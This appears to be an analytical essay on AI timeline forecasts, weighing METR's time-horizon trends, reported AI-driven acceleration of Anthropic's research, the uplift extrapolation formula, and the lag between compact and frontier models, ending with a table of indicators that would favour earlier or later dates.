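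Forecasters with short timelines cite the growth of time horizons. METR first estimated that these doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. After METR updated its tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the growth at tenfold a year. At the slower rate, the 80% horizon would grow from 3 hours 6 minutes to 8 hours in under ten months, or by early 2027. The median expert on the panel predicted that it would reach 8 hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster predicted 2028, so both groups must have expected growth to slow sharply.

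Progress may well slow. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' computation. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds only 9% to a developer's total computation if it starts at 1% of the total, but raises the total more than fivefold if it starts at half.

A more basic objection is that hours are the wrong unit. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into METR's tasks but objects to ranking them by how long people take, and to using a 50% success rate as the standard. One task, a payment-processing program, took experts almost 24 hours on average. A long job can consist of many easy steps and be less difficult than a short one that requires a rare insight. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* adds that language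 models were beating people on a reading comprehension test by 2018, when they were still useless for most tasks. Horizons have grown several times longer since both articles appeared in May 2025, but the objection to the unit still applies.

The newest evidence for the shorter forecasts is that AI is speeding up AI research. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its report on 5 November 2026. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the report, in which METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in training computation isn't the reason, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup.

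Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. (The benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.) Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. But much of their surprise depends on the central estimate, since the same calculation gives only 1.24 at the low end of METR's range.

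The group's earlier method shows how much such forecasts depend on uncertain inputs. In August, the AI Futures Project explained how it extrapolates "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. If $U$ is today's uplift, $U_{AC}$ the uplift at which AI could replace the programmers, and $T$ the time in which $U - 1$ doubles, the wait is

$$t = T \log_2\frac{U_{AC} - 1}{U - 1}$$

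Kokotajlo estimated a twofold uplift now, a doubling time of five months and a twentyfold uplift for an automated coder. These estimates put the automated coder 21 months away, in about May 2028. But he accepted that today's uplift could be as low as 1.04, the bottom of the range METR had found in a study of programmers. Starting from that figure, the automated coder would be 44 months away, in 2030.

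The November update uses several methods that mostly give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. Several of them use Anthropic's own data, including employees' estimates of their productivity, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), employees in informal polls reported becoming up to 12 times as productive, which METR considers very weak evidence. METR also warns that its index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

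Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a post in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions as a way to avoid showing others how to go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Mowshowitz, who generally expects fast progress, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

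Forecasters who expect longer timelines can point to unreliability on long tasks. A model with an 80% horizon of three hours still fails one three-hour task in five, and most jobs last longer and have less clearly defined goals. Those who expect shorter timelines can reply that reliability is improving too, since a single model doubled the 80% horizon. There is much less evidence either way for compact models.

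The other main argument for later dates is that models learn little from experience, as GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage and Epoch AI's board-game test suggest. A person who learned nothing from their first month in a job would be hard to employ in most professions.

Saved notes can partly substitute for learning on the job, and AI research may not require much of it. The AI Futures Project reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Those tasks, too, had answers that could be checked. If AI can automate research without learning on the job, it might then discover how to do so. This possibility is a major reason the short forecasts are so short, but nobody has shown that it would work.

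### Evidence about the lag

Forecasters who favor short horizons point out that compact models have regularly matched the frontier within about a year. Others reply that developers tune compact models to public benchmarks, which can make the lag look shorter than it is. This objection has a limited effect, because open models were only about four months further behind on private tests than on public ones. Even if the difference were three times as large for compact models, it would add only a year to the lag.

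The model size needed to reach a given score is falling, which is another argument for early dates. The main reason to doubt it is that small models lack knowledge. Goedecke argues that large models store more facts about the world, and that models small enough for an ordinary phone or laptop weren't powerful enough to be useful. His example of a strong model was Claude Sonnet 4, and compact models have since improved a lot at coding and reasoning. Their recall of obscure facts has barely improved, so his point about stored facts has held up better than his conclusion about usefulness. Missing knowledge could be the deciding factor for a model that can't look things up, such as one on a phone without a connection.

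Small models also depend on larger teachers, so a successful crackdown on distillation would leave their progress mostly to companies that have their own large models. A company with a generally capable compact model might then decide not to publish it, perhaps because misuse would be dangerous, and an unpublished model wouldn't count in a forecast that requires downloadable weights.

None of these arguments about compact models can account for the gap between a forecast of 2028 and one of 2050. Someone who accepts every reason for a long lag between frontier and compact models might add three or four years to the date for frontier models, or more for a model that runs offline on a phone. A forecaster who defends a date around 2050 has to argue that frontier models will take decades to become generally capable, and the best evidence for that is their failures on long tasks and in learning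 from experience. An early date likewise requires frontier models to become generally capable soon, even if compression is quick.

### What would move each side

| What to watch | Would favour earlier dates | Would favour later dates |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rate of progress | still twice the old rate, or faster, in late 2027 | back to the old rate by then |
| AI researchers | a leading company no longer needs human researchers by the end of 2027 | it still depends on them at the end of 2028 |
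| 80% time horizon | 8 hours well before 2028 | still under 8 hours in 2030 |
| Learning from experience | steady improvement at an unfamiliar job without retraining | little or no improvement despite more capable models |
| Lag on long, private tests for models up to 40 billion parameters | under a year | over two years and growing |
| Compact models trained without a larger teacher | about as good as distilled ones | much worse |

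The hardest tests for the two sides are in the rows on AI researchers and time horizons. If human researchers are still essential at the end of 2028, and no one has deliberately slowed development, the November forecast will be wrong by at least a year. If models complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time in 2027, the median expert will be wrong by about three years on a question much easier than AGI. That would be a good reason to distrust the 2050 date.

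Learning from experience is the most informative thing to watch for general capability, because progress there would remove one of the best arguments for a late frontier date. If a compact model did the learning, that would also suggest a short lag. The lag on private tests is the easiest to measure, since it needs only existing models and unpublished tasks. Anthropic plans to publish its own analysis of its rate of progress within weeks of METR's report. That analysis would be more persuasive if it included some of the evidence that Anthropic removed from the report.
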